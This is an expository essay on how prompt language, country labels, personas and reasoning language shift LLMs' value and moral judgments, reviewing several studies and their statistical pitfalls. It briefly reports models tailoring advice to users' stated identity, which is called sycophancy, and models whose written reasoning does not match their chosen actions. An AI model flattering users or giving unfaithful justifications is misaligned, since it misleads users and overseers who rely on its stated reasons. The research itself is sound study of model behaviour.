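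Studies vary the stated culture separately from the prompt language by adding either a country label, such as "I am from India", or a *cultural persona*, which tells the model to answer as an Indian would. A label leaves open whether the user's country should affect the answer.

### The two-by-two design

In the simplest crossed design, researchers ask each question four ways, in English and in the native language, each with and without a culture label. Suppose a model gives advice on family conflicts, and raters score the advice from 1 (put the family first) to 5 (put yourself first). The average scores below are invented.

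| | No label | With label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Native language | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Effect of the language | −0.4 | −0.1 | |

The main effect of language is the average of its effects without and with the label, which is −0.25. The main effect of the label is −0.55. The interaction is the amount by which the label changes the effect of language:

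*(3.2 − 3.3) − (3.6 − 4.0) = +0.3*.

If the two effects added up, the native-language prompt with the label would score 4.0 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 2.9, but it scores 3.2.

This pattern suggests that language partly acts as a cue to the user's country. When the prompt doesn't name a country, Hindi makes it more likely that the user is Indian, and the model adjusts its advice. Once the user has named the country, the language adds little information. On this reading, 0.3 points of the original 0.4-point gap come from the cue, and the other 0.1 comes from something else about the Hindi prompt, such as its translation or the language in which the model reasons.

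Translation and competence are less likely to explain the part of the difference that disappears when the label is added. A harsh word in the Hindi text should lower the score by about the same amount with or without the label. However, the label might influence the answer so strongly that the rest of the prompt hardly matters, which would also hide the effect of a bad translation.

A saturated scale could also produce this pattern. Suppose raters almost never score below 3, because the advice nearly always leaves the user some choice. Without the label, scores are 1.0 above this floor in English and 0.6 above it in the native language; with the label, they are 0.3 and 0.2 above it. Switching to the native language therefore reduces the distance to the floor by 40% without the label and 33% with it. Measured this way, the label hardly changes the effect of language, so there is almost no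 interaction. Researchers can guard against this problem by checking whether individual scores cluster at one value, and by including dilemmas on which the label raises scores or leaves them in the middle of the scale.

Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 0.1, each main effect has a standard error of 0.1 and the interaction has a standard error of 0.2. The main effect of language would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero and the interaction only 1.5. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as much data. Using the same dilemmas in all four cells helps, because differences between dilemmas cancel out.

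### Mismatched labels

A Hindi prompt from a self-declared American is a better test of whether language acts as a cue to the user's country. The American label should keep scores well above the floor, leaving room for Hindi to lower them. Suppose the English prompt with the American label scores 4.1. If Hindi acts mostly as a cue, the explicit label should override it, and the Hindi prompt should score about 4.0. If the saturated scale caused the interaction, the Hindi prompt should score about 3.7.

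A result between these two would be ambiguous. An American who writes in Hindi may well have an Indian family, and a model could reasonably take that into account. The user could instead say, "I am an American who learned Hindi at university", as long as the English version contains the same sentence.

Any personal detail might change the advice, so the prompts without a label should include a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday". Even then, the label may stand out more in one language than in the other. People in India who write in Hindi rarely say that they are from India, so stating it may lead the model to give the country more weight.

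Some languages are better cues to a user's country than others. A prompt in Japanese points almost entirely to Japan, but one in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries. If models use language as a cue to country, adding a country label should change their answers to Spanish prompts more than their answers to Japanese ones.

### Advice to users from ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the user's family is pressing them to marry a suitable person for whom they feel nothing. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 then scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

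The English prompts without a label were the baseline, with an average score of 4.23. The table gives the averages for the other three cells. Each country's figure is based on 30 answers, one from each model to each dilemma.

| Language and country | Native language, no label | English, with label | Native language, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (India) | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Chinese (China) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
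| Spanish (Mexico) | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Japanese (Japan) | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Korean (South Korea) | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| German (Germany) | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| All nine countries outside the US | 3.94 | 3.71 | 3.74 |

The Hindi scores closely follow the invented pattern. Switching from English to Hindi lowers the score by 1.08 points without the label, but by only 0.12 with it. Hindi alone has nearly the same effect as saying "I am from India" in English, as one would expect if the model infers the country from the language. Spanish and Japanese also fit this explanation, since the label lowers the score by 0.53 in Spanish and 0.27 in Japanese. Chinese fits less well, because the label lowers the score by 0.45 even though Chinese is also a fairly good cue to the country.

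The baseline makes these comparisons less certain. An unlabeled English prompt is the same for every country, so the baseline needs only one set of answers, but the scoring prompt named the user's country. The judges scored the baseline answers as advice to an American and the unlabeled Hindi answers as advice to an Indian, so part of the drop could come from the judges' own expectations. The Nigerian data provide a small check because the native-language prompts for Nigeria were also in English. Answers to the unlabeled Nigerian prompts scored 4.17 as advice to a Nigerian, only 0.06 below the American baseline.

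The two judges' scores also correlated only modestly (0.575), so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. No human raters checked the scores, and the prompts were translated with Google Translate.

The cleanest test of language compares native-language and English prompts that both include the label, because the judges then associate both with the same country. Native-language prompts made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.144 points (*p* = .017) and Gemini's more individualist by 0.139 (*p* = .034). GPT-5.4's advice became more individualist by 0.094, but the change was not significant (*p* = .097).

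A Bonferroni correction for three tests, one per model, lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .0167. Claude's result narrowly misses this threshold, and Gemini's is clearly short of it. The difference between the two models, 0.283, has better support than either effect alone. A rough calculation from the reported p-values puts it about three standard errors from zero. Judges' bias for or against native-language answers could not easily explain the difference, since it should shift both models' scores in the same direction. But the whole comparison uses only ten dilemmas, and answers to the same dilemma in different countries are not independent.

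The data don't establish Jeripity Venkata's claim that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, because GPT-5.4's estimated language effect is two thirds the size of Gemini's and could be real. The description of Gemini as more individualist in native languages holds only when the prompt states a country. When it doesn't, native-language prompts moved Gemini's advice 0.75 standard deviations in the collectivist direction relative to the American baseline. This reversal makes sense if Gemini mainly infers the user's country from the language when no country is stated, while some weaker effect of the language remains when one is.

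### Personas in value surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about which acts can be justified. The prompts were in English or Chinese, and they told the model that it was American, that it was Chinese, or nothing about its nationality. The six conditions included mismatches, such as telling a model in Chinese that it was American. Each model answered 20 times in each condition.

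The researchers then measured how similar each model's average answers were to those of individual Chinese and American respondents. They first standardized the answers to remove any tendency to give high or low ratings throughout, so the measure captures priority shifts but not level shifts.

When the prompt language matched the respondents' nationality, the similarity between the models' answers and theirs rose by 0.017 on the MFQ-2 and 0.042 on the World Values Survey. A matching persona raised it by 0.014 and 0.038. The two effects were nearly additive, with interactions of only 0.003 (*p* = .30) and 0.006 (*p* = .01). Both were small compared with the models' American leaning. On the World Values Survey, answers without a persona were about 0.30 more similar to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents.

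The small interactions between language and persona suggest that language is more than a cue to nationality. On the World Values Survey, prompting in the respondents' language raised the similarity between their answers and the model's by about 0.045 when the persona matched the respondents and by 0.039 when it contradicted them. The prompt stated a nationality in both cases, so language should have added little if it were only a cue. But the persona described the model, not the user, so the model could still have guessed the user's nationality from the language.

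Poor command of Chinese could also produce the gain from a matching language, even if Chinese prompts don't bring out Chinese values. Suppose the answers have a similarity of 0.58 to Americans' and 0.28 to Chinese respondents', roughly as in this study, and that poor command of Chinese reduces both by 10%. Similarity to Americans falls by 0.058 and similarity to Chinese respondents by 0.028. Although both similarities fall, the calculation gives a language effect of +0.015, because the gap between them is larger with English prompts than with Chinese ones. A 28% reduction would produce the whole effect of 0.042.

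Without a persona, five models refused at least one World Values Survey question, such as the one on abortion, all 20 times they were asked, so Haslett and colleagues excluded them from that analysis. They excluded only three from the analysis with personas, so the results with and without a persona come from different sets of models. The standard errors of about 0.001 also make the results look more precise than they are, because they reflect the thousands of human respondents more than the variation among 20 models.

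In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested 10 models on 63 survey items in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The items came from the World Values Survey and the Values Survey Module, which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures. Native-speaker volunteers corrected the translations.

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. One used the local language and asked the model to answer "from the perspective of a human". The other two asked for the perspective of a person from a named culture, for example an Indian person, either in the local language or in English. The first is a useful control because it asks for role-play without naming a culture. The 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* explains that without the instruction to answer as a human, some models alternated between human and machine perspectives.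 GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes rated it not important at all because an AI needs none.

Prompt language changed the models' answers about as much as the persona did, but it aligned them much less with survey data. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers across countries with those of people in the same countries. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.44 with a persona in an English prompt, and 0.38 with a persona in a local-language prompt. On Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, the figures were 0.10, 0.53 and 0.28.

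Adding the local language to a persona made the match worse on average. This can happen if the language adds variation that has little to do with how people differ. For example, if a persona alone gives a correlation of 0.5, adding an equal amount of unrelated variation cuts it to about 0.35. Uneven translations may account for some of this variation. In the official surveys, the item on casual sex refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. But human respondents answered those same translations, so using them should also have helped the local-language prompts match the respondents' answers.

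A second measure, calculated separately for each country, is how closely the model's pattern of answers across 23 questions matches that of the country's people. On this measure, the two kinds of persona prompt did about equally well on average, but the results varied by country.

| Correlation with people in the target country | Local language only | Local language and persona | English and persona |
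|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 11 countries | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

For China and India, the persona worked better in the local language than in English. The models' answers resembled those of Dutch, German, American and Japanese respondents whatever the prompt, so the high Dutch figures are weak evidence of steering. A researcher who looked only at the Netherlands might overestimate how well Dutch prompts bring out Dutch values.

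The study can't fully estimate how prompt language and stated culture interact. An English prompt that names no country produces one set of answers for all 11 countries, so those answers can't be correlated with differences between countries. The researchers ran their tests in late 2024 and April 2025, on models that are now far behind the leading ones.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, did test English and Chinese prompts both with and without a Chinese persona. They used six models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and measured how far the models' scores on Hofstede's dimensions were from those of Chinese respondents. Compared with plain English prompts, Chinese prompts reduced the total distance by 15.2%, English prompts with a Chinese persona by 29.8%, and Chinese prompts with the persona by 21.5%, so here too the persona worked better in English. Both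 DeepSeek models' scores were closer to those of the United States than to those of China in every condition. However, the researchers had reworded the questions to ask about "the average person", so the models may have been predicting other people's answers more than giving their own.

### Describing the user, playing a role or predicting an answer

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country and found that such differences in wording matter. One prompt stated that the user came from the country, another asked the model to answer as a person from there, and a third asked it to predict how such a person would answer. All three should get the same reply when the question is whether a 20-year-old American is old enough to drive, but there is no obvious reason why they should when the question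 is about values.

The researchers put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, covering seven languages and 13 countries. They used each model's answers to plain English prompts as its baseline. *Shift* is how far an answer is from that baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Alignment* is how much closer the answer is than the baseline to the distribution of human answers, and it is negative if the answer is farther away. The table gives shift first and alignment second.

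| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / +0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.166 / +0.007 | 0.150 / +0.018 | 0.168 / +0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
| Persona | 0.193 / +0.031 | 0.192 / +0.019 | 0.216 / +0.059 | 0.216 / +0.020 |
| Prediction | 0.261 / +0.073 | 0.209 / +0.019 | 0.238 / +0.075 | 0.255 / +0.034 |

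Changing only the prompt language noticeably shifted every model's answers, but it moved three of the four slightly away from the answers of people who speak that language. Asking for a prediction produced the largest shift in all four models and the best alignment in all but Claude, which aligned practically equally well under all three country prompts. The best results closed only about a fifth of the gap between the model's answers and those of the human respondents. Alignment improved most on conspicuous topics such as religion and gender roles, and less on trust in institutions and democracy.

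The alignment scores are also limited because they compare one answer with a whole population. A model can improve its alignment just by moving to the middle of the scale, without using any information about the country. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, an answer of 3 is on average 1.2 points from theirs, while an answer of 5 is 2 points away. Missing answers also make the scores uncertain. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, so bounds that allow for the missing answers would be wide.

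The design also isn't fully crossed, because Wedgwood and colleagues wrote the country prompts in the local language. They therefore can't say how naming a non-English-speaking country would affect answers in English. Their results still show why the instructions in persona studies should be checked before the studies are compared. In GPT-5.4, naming the user's country moved the answers only slightly more than the language already had, while asking for a prediction nearly doubled the shift. A researcher could therefore report a weak or a strong effect of culture in the same model, depending on one sentence in the prompt.

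### Objections to using personas as a test of culture

Even if an Indian persona and a Hindi prompt both make a model's advice more family-centered, the language gap may not be cultural, because the persona may only be eliciting a stereotype. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini described a Dutch person's ideal job as running bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, asked to answer as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

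Less obvious stereotypes than this can also change the scores. Jeripity Venkata argues that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than surveys show them to be. Stating the country in English lowered the score to 3.50, while using Japanese alone lowered it only to 3.90, so the label had the larger effect. But the survey comparison is doubtful. It places Japan at 5.00 out of 5 on both divorce and religion, supposedly on the questions' full response scales. A national average could reach the end of the scale only if nearly everyone gave the most extreme answer.

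A model can learn such stereotypes entirely from English text, including what outsiders have written about India. A strong persona effect then shows what the model associates with Indians. Measuring the effect in English has the advantage of avoiding translation, but this also means it can't rule out a mistranslated word in the Hindi prompts as the cause of the gap between the model's Hindi and English answers.

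Another objection is that models that have learned to please people may give a self-declared Indian the advice they predict an Indian would want, whatever values Hindi text would bring out. Jeripity Venkata calls this sycophancy to stated identity. It probably isn't the whole explanation for country effects, because the models' answers in the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues shifted most when they had to predict a stranger's answer and the user had stated no identity. Those larger shifts suggest that the models have learned generalizations about each country that only partly affect their advice to people from there.

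A weak persona effect is also poor evidence against a cultural cause for the gap. Safety training may have made the model's answers more stable across assigned roles than across languages. The label may also add little because the prompt language already conveys the same information. In Jeripity Venkata's data, "I am from India" lowered the score by 1.18 points in English but by only 0.22 in Hindi. A researcher who tested the label only in Hindi might conclude that the user's country hardly mattered, when the model had probably already inferred it from the language.

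Comparing individual items gives more information than comparing averages. If the model treats Hindi as a cue to the user's country, the items whose answers change most when a country label is added to the English prompt should also change most when the prompt is in Hindi without a label. If the gap comes from mistranslated words, the Hindi shifts should cluster in the items that contain those words, whether or not the label changes the answers to those items.

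This comparison can be misleading because both shifts are differences from the same English scores without a label. An English score that is too high by chance makes both shifts look like drops. If all the scores are equally noisy and neither the language nor the label has any effect, the two sets of shifts will still have a correlation of about 0.5. The researcher can avoid this by using one set of English wordings to calculate the language shifts and another to calculate the label shifts. If the shifts still match, Hindi probably works much like a statement that the user is Indian. The model could still be responding with a caricature of India, and the researcher needs the answers of actual Indians to check.

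## Separating the language of the question from the language of the reasoning

When a researcher translates a dilemma into Chinese, the model usually reasons in Chinese as well, so a changed verdict could come from how the model reads the dilemma or how it reasons about it. Country labels don't separate these two causes, because switching the prompt language still changes both. Many studies have this problem. For example, Farid and colleagues wrote each prompt in the target language and made sure the model reasoned in it.

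Better translations may reduce the gap if the model interprets the question differently in each language. If it instead reasons differently in each language, a developer could have it reason in one language for all users.

### The four-cell design

Li and colleagues gave models stories in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. The model had to say whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly. Let *Y(s, r)* be the share of narrators it blamed when the story was in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, with *E* for English and *C* for Chinese. The two effects are

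*Δ_story = ½ ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )*

*Δ_reasoning = ½ ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )*.

Each formula changes one language while holding the other fixed, then averages the size of the change. The Chinese company Baidu's model Ernie 4.5 gives the clearest example. It blamed these shares of narrators in a set of stories from Reddit:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
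|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

A study with only the two matched cells, where the story and the reasoning are in the same language, would find a drop from 54.9% to 30.9% but could not show whether the story language or the reasoning language caused it. With all four cells, changing the reasoning language shifts the rate by an average of ½(21.2 + 26.5), or about 23.9 points, and changing the story language shifts it by an average of ½(2.5 + 2.8), or about 2.7.

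### Results for nine models

Li and colleagues used 847 English dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas from an existing benchmark. They rewrote the Chinese dilemmas as first-person stories like the Reddit posts. Language models translated each set into the other language, and two bilingual speakers checked a sample. Nine models completed all four cells: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

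On average, changing the reasoning language moved the share of narrators blamed by 7.16 points on the Reddit stories and 6.88 on the Chinese ones. Changing the story language moved it by 3.46 and 3.34 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the story language.

The paper's published cell rates don't quite reproduce these averages. Applying the formulas to the rates gives 11.3 points for reasoning and 7.2 for the story on the Reddit set, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese set. The Reddit discrepancy comes mainly from Grok, GPT-OSS and GLM. Grok's rates also look doubtful because they imply that its share of blamed narrators rose by 19.2 points when only the reasoning language changed, yet the paper reports that this change altered only 12.0% of its verdicts. The two figures can't both be right unless they cover different stories. For the other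 six models, the published Reddit rates give 10.0 points for reasoning and 3.8 for the story, so the main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful rates.

The result also held when Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models with Google Translate. Changing the reasoning language moved the models' answers by 7.79 points on average, and changing the story's language moved them by 3.35. However, these averages describe few of the models well. Without Ernie, which moved by 27.9 points when its reasoning language changed, they fall to 4.9 and 2.9. In five of the eight models (Claude, GLM, GPT-OSS, Grok and Qwen), the effect of the reasoning language was between 0.7 and 1.15 times that of the story language. Researchers therefore can't assume that the reasoning language matters twice as much in their own model without testing it.

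### Net shifts and changed verdicts

Li and colleagues also counted *flips*, the stories on which a verdict changed. These counts seem to contradict the averages. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language caused 0.82 to 1.15 times as many flips as changing the story language. On the Chinese stories, the ratio was 0.56 to 0.73 for four models, so changing the story language caused more flips in those models.

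The two results are compatible because flips in opposite directions cancel in a net rate. If a share *u* of verdicts changes to blame and a share *d* changes away from it, the flip rate is *u + d* but the net shift is *u − d*. On the Chinese stories, changing the story language flipped 17.1% of Claude's verdicts, but the published rates moved by only about 1 point, so roughly 9% must have flipped one way and 8% the other. Changing the reasoning language flipped 10.1%, but the rates moved by about 3.5 points because a larger share of the flips went in the same direction.

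Many of the flips may come from the new wording rather than from Chinese itself. Translating the stories changed between 12% and 28% of verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a rate within that range just by retelling English stories from another point of view. Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero and had no reworded English versions for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of new wording.

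Noise also inflates the averages, because the formulas use absolute values. If 15% of 800 verdicts flip at random, with no preferred direction, the net shift will average zero over many experiments, but its absolute size will average about 1.1 points. That is a sizable part of the 3.46 points for the story language and a smaller part of the 7.16 for the reasoning language.

Another difference between the two manipulations biases the comparison toward the reasoning language. Every story has its own translation, so accidental changes in tone partly cancel across hundreds of stories. The instruction about reasoning has only one wording per language, so any accidental effect of that wording applies to every verdict in that language. An experiment should therefore use several versions of the instruction in each language.

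Li and colleagues used a regression that keeps the direction of each change, which absolute values discard. Reasoning in Chinese made the models significantly more lenient on both sets (p < .001). The language of the story had no consistent effect, making some models harsher and others more lenient.

### A level shift or a priority shift

The greater leniency could be a level shift, with a little less blame for everyone, or a priority shift. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how much each narrator was guided by considerations such as care, equality and loyalty, on a scale from −2 to +2. They then fitted

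*log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ β_d x_d*,

where *p* is the probability of blame, *x_d* is the rating for consideration *d*, and *β_d* is how strongly that consideration affects the verdict. The intercept *β₀* represents general harshness. There were seven considerations, because the researchers split authority into family authority, such as a parent's, and institutional authority, such as an employer's.

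Ernie again shows the pattern clearly. When it reasoned about English Reddit stories in Chinese instead of English, its intercept fell from 0.218 to −0.729, which lowers the probability of blame from 55% to 33% for a narrator rated zero on everything. The coefficient for care barely changed, from −0.759 to −0.753, so one more point for care roughly halved the odds of blame in both languages.

The seven coefficients kept a similar order across the models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88 and none below 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. A developer might be able to correct this shift by adjusting the threshold for blame, without changing what the model values.

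This is good evidence that no broad reordering took place, but coefficients can change in size without changing order. Grok's coefficient for purity, for example, went from −0.07 to −0.32 between the two matched cells. The purity ratings are unreliable, however, because the language models often disagreed with human raters about them.

The flips also don't fit a pure level shift. If reasoning in Chinese only raised the threshold for blame, every flip would go from blame to no blame. In an analysis of eight models on the Reddit stories, 68% of the flips between reasoning languages went that way and 32% went the opposite way. Some of the 32% must be noise, but some may reflect reasons specific to a story, which seven general ratings would miss.

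One story in the paper suggests such a reason. A couple staying with relatives shower together, and their hosts ask them to stop. With everything in English, the model blamed the hosts for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. With everything in Chinese, it sided with the hosts on the grounds that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. The researchers chose this case because the verdict changed, so it can't show how common such reasons are, but it does raise the question of why the model mentioned Chinese family culture.

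### Did the reasoning language cause the change?

The instruction used to get Chinese reasoning may be responsible, because it assigns a persona as well as a language. Li and colleagues told the model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese."

Ernie's results suggest that this matters. The researchers checked which language the models reasoned in and found that, when given the Chinese dilemmas in the original Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it blamed 43.6% of narrators when told to be an English speaker and 31.5% when told to be a Chinese speaker. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, the reasoning language can't explain the 12-point difference. The persona could explain it, or the language of the short explanation given with each verdict, which the instruction also set.

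Six other models followed the instruction more reliably, reasoning in English about Chinese stories more than 90% of the time. In these six, the reasoning language moved verdict rates by 5.17 points and the story language by 3.54. In the remaining three, the figures were 10.71 and 3.13. The ratio of the reasoning-language effect to the story-language effect therefore falls from about 2 across all nine models to 1.46 for the six alone. Even a model that starts in the right language may switch partway through. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) observed models returning to English while they were supposed to reason in Japanese.

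A researcher should check the language of every reasoning text and report the results with and without the texts in the wrong language. Dropping those texts altogether could bias the results, because a model may switch languages more often on difficult or sensitive stories.

To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues gave three models 30 stories and told them to answer in Chinese but apply the same ethical standards as in English. The original Chinese prompt had changed 50.0% of Ernie's verdicts, 28.6% of Qwen's and 11.5% of Claude's, compared with the standard English prompt. With the new instruction, these figures fell to 36.7%, 25.0% and 7.7%. The decreases match four stories for Ernie and one each for Qwen and Claude, so the test is far too small to show how much of the effect an instruction can remove. A model may also be unable to follow such an instruction, because it would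 first need to know what verdict it would have given in English.

A better approach is to specify the reasoning language without assigning a persona, as Touchent (2026) did in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which tested English and Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the adviser to a fictional country that was about to win a strategy game and could destroy its defenseless opponent with nuclear weapons. The prompt didn't mention morality or civilians. An added sentence told the model to write all its analysis in English or in Japanese. Each condition had 30 runs.

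| Share of runs in which the model launched | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

By the formulas above, the reasoning language changed the launch rate by 64.5 points and the prompt language changed it by 21.5. Translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the English prompt was the same in both cells apart from the name of the language. This makes it less likely that Li and colleagues' results come from the persona alone. However, the test used one scenario and one model, and naming Japanese may itself suggest a Japanese point of view.

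In Touchent's experiment, such an instruction also changed the model's decisions without any change of language. With an English prompt and no instruction about reasoning, the model launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to analyze the situation in English raised this to 93%, nearly as large a change as switching from English to Japanese reasoning. Ordinary users don't give such an instruction, so every experiment of this kind needs conditions without it.

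When reasoning in Japanese, the models often mentioned moral costs and lost lives. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings, but none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. In the main experiment, which gave no instruction about reasoning, French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero in this scenario. The results therefore support an effect of the reasoning language more strongly than they support this cultural explanation.

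### Length and hidden computation

Reasoning in Chinese may also lead to different verdicts because it is shorter. Eight models wrote about a quarter as many characters in Chinese as in English, and Li and colleagues found that lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. If the models weighed fewer points in Chinese, equally short reasoning in another language might also have made them lenient.

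Character counts are a poor way to compare the length of English and Chinese reasoning. An English word takes up about six characters, including the space, while its Chinese equivalent takes about one and a half. Even a faithful Chinese translation of the English reasoning would therefore have only about a quarter as many characters. Researchers could instead count the considerations in each text, or translate all the Chinese reasoning into English before measuring it.

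The written reasoning also may not show how the model reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and found that some models systematically chose actions that did not match their stated justifications. If a model settles on a verdict before it writes anything, the reasoning it then writes in the required language may only justify that verdict.

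Li and colleagues acknowledged this and tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. They held the story language fixed and compared the English and Chinese reasoning for the same story. Verdicts flipped in 19.3% of all pairs, 14.5% of those with the most similar reasoning, and 2.9% of those in which the final explanations were also very similar. The last figure is weak evidence, because an explanation of why the narrator was wrong will differ from an explanation of why the narrator was right.

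A more direct test would be to take reasoning that the model wrote in English, remove the verdict, translate the rest into Chinese and have the model finish from there. If it reaches the same verdict as before, the content of the reasoning probably matters more than its language. If the verdict changes, the language or the translation has an effect even when the arguments are the same. This test works only with models that let the user supply the beginning of the reasoning.

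### Bilinguals and the foreign-language effect

Researchers often compare these results with the foreign-language effect in humans. The best-known demonstration is *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014), in which 317 people in four countries were randomly assigned to read a dilemma in their native language or in one they had learned later. A train will kill five people unless the participant pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Of those who read the dilemma in their native language, 20% said they would push him, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign language.

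A second experiment with 725 students found a larger difference, 18% in their native language against 44% in a foreign one. The students also considered a version in which they could save the five by switching the train to a track where it would kill one person. Language made almost no difference in that version, where 81% would pull the switch in their native language and 80% in the foreign one.

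The switch dilemma helps rule out the possibility that people misunderstood the text and answered at random. About 81% of the participants would have to answer at random to raise the share who push the man from 18% to 44%. The share who pull the switch would then fall from 81% to about 56%, but no such drop occurred. The contrast between the dilemmas also suggests a shift in priorities, because a general increase in willingness to sacrifice people should have affected both. However, the share who pull the switch may already have been too high to rise further.

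Later work has made the effect look smaller. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Italians answering in a foreign language were also more willing to push the man (40% against 12.8%). They were somewhat more willing to pull the switch (67.7% against 53.8%), but with 104 people this difference was not significant. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a meta-analysis that found an effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, and even there it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. The review suggests that the effect may be unreliable, or that a foreign language may influence judgments in several ways. If those influences work in opposite directions, they would partly cancel, as flips do in models.

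Psychologists also disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues favored the usual emotional explanation. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* instead proposes that a foreign language weakens people's access to social and moral norms, which they usually learn in their native language. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) tested the idea that people feel less sure of their first answer in a foreign language and so are more likely to reconsider it.

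Proficiency also seems to matter. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, the share of people willing to push the man rose in the foreign language by 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and by 20 among more proficient ones. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect of language on the choices of 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish well since childhood.

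### Can a language prime its culture?

These explanations concern how familiar a speaker is with a language. Another explanation is cultural priming, in which using a language brings to mind the norms of the people who speak it. A bilingual person might then give more traditional answers in one language even if both are equally familiar. Cultural priming is the closest human parallel to cultural conditioning in a model.

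Costa and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They reasoned that Spanish might prime collectivist norms, which could make people more willing to sacrifice one person for the group, so they included native speakers of both languages. The table shows the share of participants who would push the man.

| | Answered in English | Answered in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 18% | 40% |
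| Native Spanish speakers | 47% | 19% |

Each group was more willing to push the man in its foreign language. If Spanish primed collectivist norms, both groups should have been more willing in Spanish. Averaged over the two groups, 43.5% were willing to push him in a foreign language and 18.5% in their native one, compared with 32.5% in English and 29.5% in Spanish. All students in a classroom received the same language, so their answers were not fully independent, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of culture.

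This doesn't rule out cultural priming in general. The participants had learned the foreign language at school and had spent, on average, less than three months in a country where people speak it. They may have known little about its culture that the language could bring to mind. A study of people who grew up with two cultures would be a better test, particularly if it used questions on which those cultures disagree.

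Attempts to find priming in models have also had mixed results. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and English prompts on tasks in which East Asian and Western people tend to think differently. With Chinese prompts, the models' answers moved in the expected direction on some tasks but not others, and the results on a scene interpretation task contradicted the cultural hypothesis. The tasks tested styles of thinking, so they provide only indirect evidence about moral values.

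### Comparing bilinguals with models

The human experiments support using a crossed design for models, but they can't show whether the language of reading or the language of reasoning causes the difference in answers. Costa and colleagues used the assigned language throughout, even when the experimenter talked with participants, and nobody can reliably control which language a person thinks in. Their experiments therefore correspond only to the matched cells.

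The emotional explanation is also hard to apply to models. A model learns Chinese largely from text written by fluent speakers, so it may pick up the associations that a classroom learner lacks. The human experiments also mostly measure willingness to sacrifice one person for several, which is different from leniency toward a narrator who has quarreled with a relative.

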